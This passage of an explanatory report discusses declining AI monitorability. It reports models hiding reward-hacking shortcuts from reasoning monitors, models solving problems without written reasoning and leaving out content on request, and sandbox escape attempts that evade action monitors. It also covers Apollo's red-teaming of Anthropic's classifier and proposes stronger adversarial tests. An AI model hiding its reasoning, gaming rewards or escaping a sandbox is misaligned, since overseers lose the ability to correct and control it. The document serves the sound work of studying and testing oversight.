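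Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

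A monitor that could catch only the shortcuts a model mentions would have caught at most 89% of all shortcuts at the start of training and 64% at the end. This was a small run and not part of any product, but a customer who received such a model might think its behaviour had improved, because its reasoning would look cleaner.

In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

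Models can now do more without writing down their reasoning. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to an account of AISI's findings in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Models AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when AISI explicitly told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often they do this unprompted.

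A monitor can avoid the problem by ignoring reasoning and judging only actions. Anthropic chose this approach for auto mode partly so that an agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. But AISI found that monitoring actions has become less reliable too. In its least protected simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

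That was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs. If it made one attempt in each remaining run, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost all the cases that required the most complex actions.

Anthropic considers monitoring a model's reasoning and monitoring its actions complementary, because a model that hides its reasoning may still take a suspicious action, and one whose actions look harmless may reveal its purpose in its reasoning. This is a good argument for using both, though their declining reliability weakens it. Detection based on a model's internal activity might partly compensate, but many companies can't access that activity.

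AISI researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had forecast the decline in May in *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts. Before AISI published the December results, Taylor described oversight at the time as decent in a personal comment on the report, and wrote that AI systems that deliberately do bad things "can usually be caught".

### Testing against an opponent that reacts

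Testing a monitor against a fixed list of forbidden actions can show whether it catches what its makers already know about. OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, and an evasive agent will respond to the monitor in ways that no list can include.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, went somewhat beyond a fixed list in a two-week test of auto mode. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones, with suggested fixes. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

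The results on unseen attacks are good evidence that Anthropic did more than memorise the examples. But Apollo ran the same unseen set before and after the repair, so the results don't show how well the new version would work against attackers who could respond to it.

A more demanding test would let an agent see the same refusals as in real work and continue until it succeeded, gave up or triggered a stopping rule. The company would count the sessions that ended in a leak, not the share of individual attempts that the control blocked. It would also need to:

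- let the opponent try again after every repair, while rerunning the old attempts in case the repair weakened something else
- include honest agents that meet the same blocks, to measure interrupted work
- send the alerts to the usual staff without warning, to measure how long they take to stop a session
- run everything in a sealed copy of the workplace, since several of the incidents in 2026 began as tests.

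To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of sessions end in a leak, the company would have to run at least 299 independent test sessions without a leak, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. That result would apply only to opponents like the one the company used, with the same number of attempts. A new model might behave differently, so the company would have to repeat the test before switching its agents to it.
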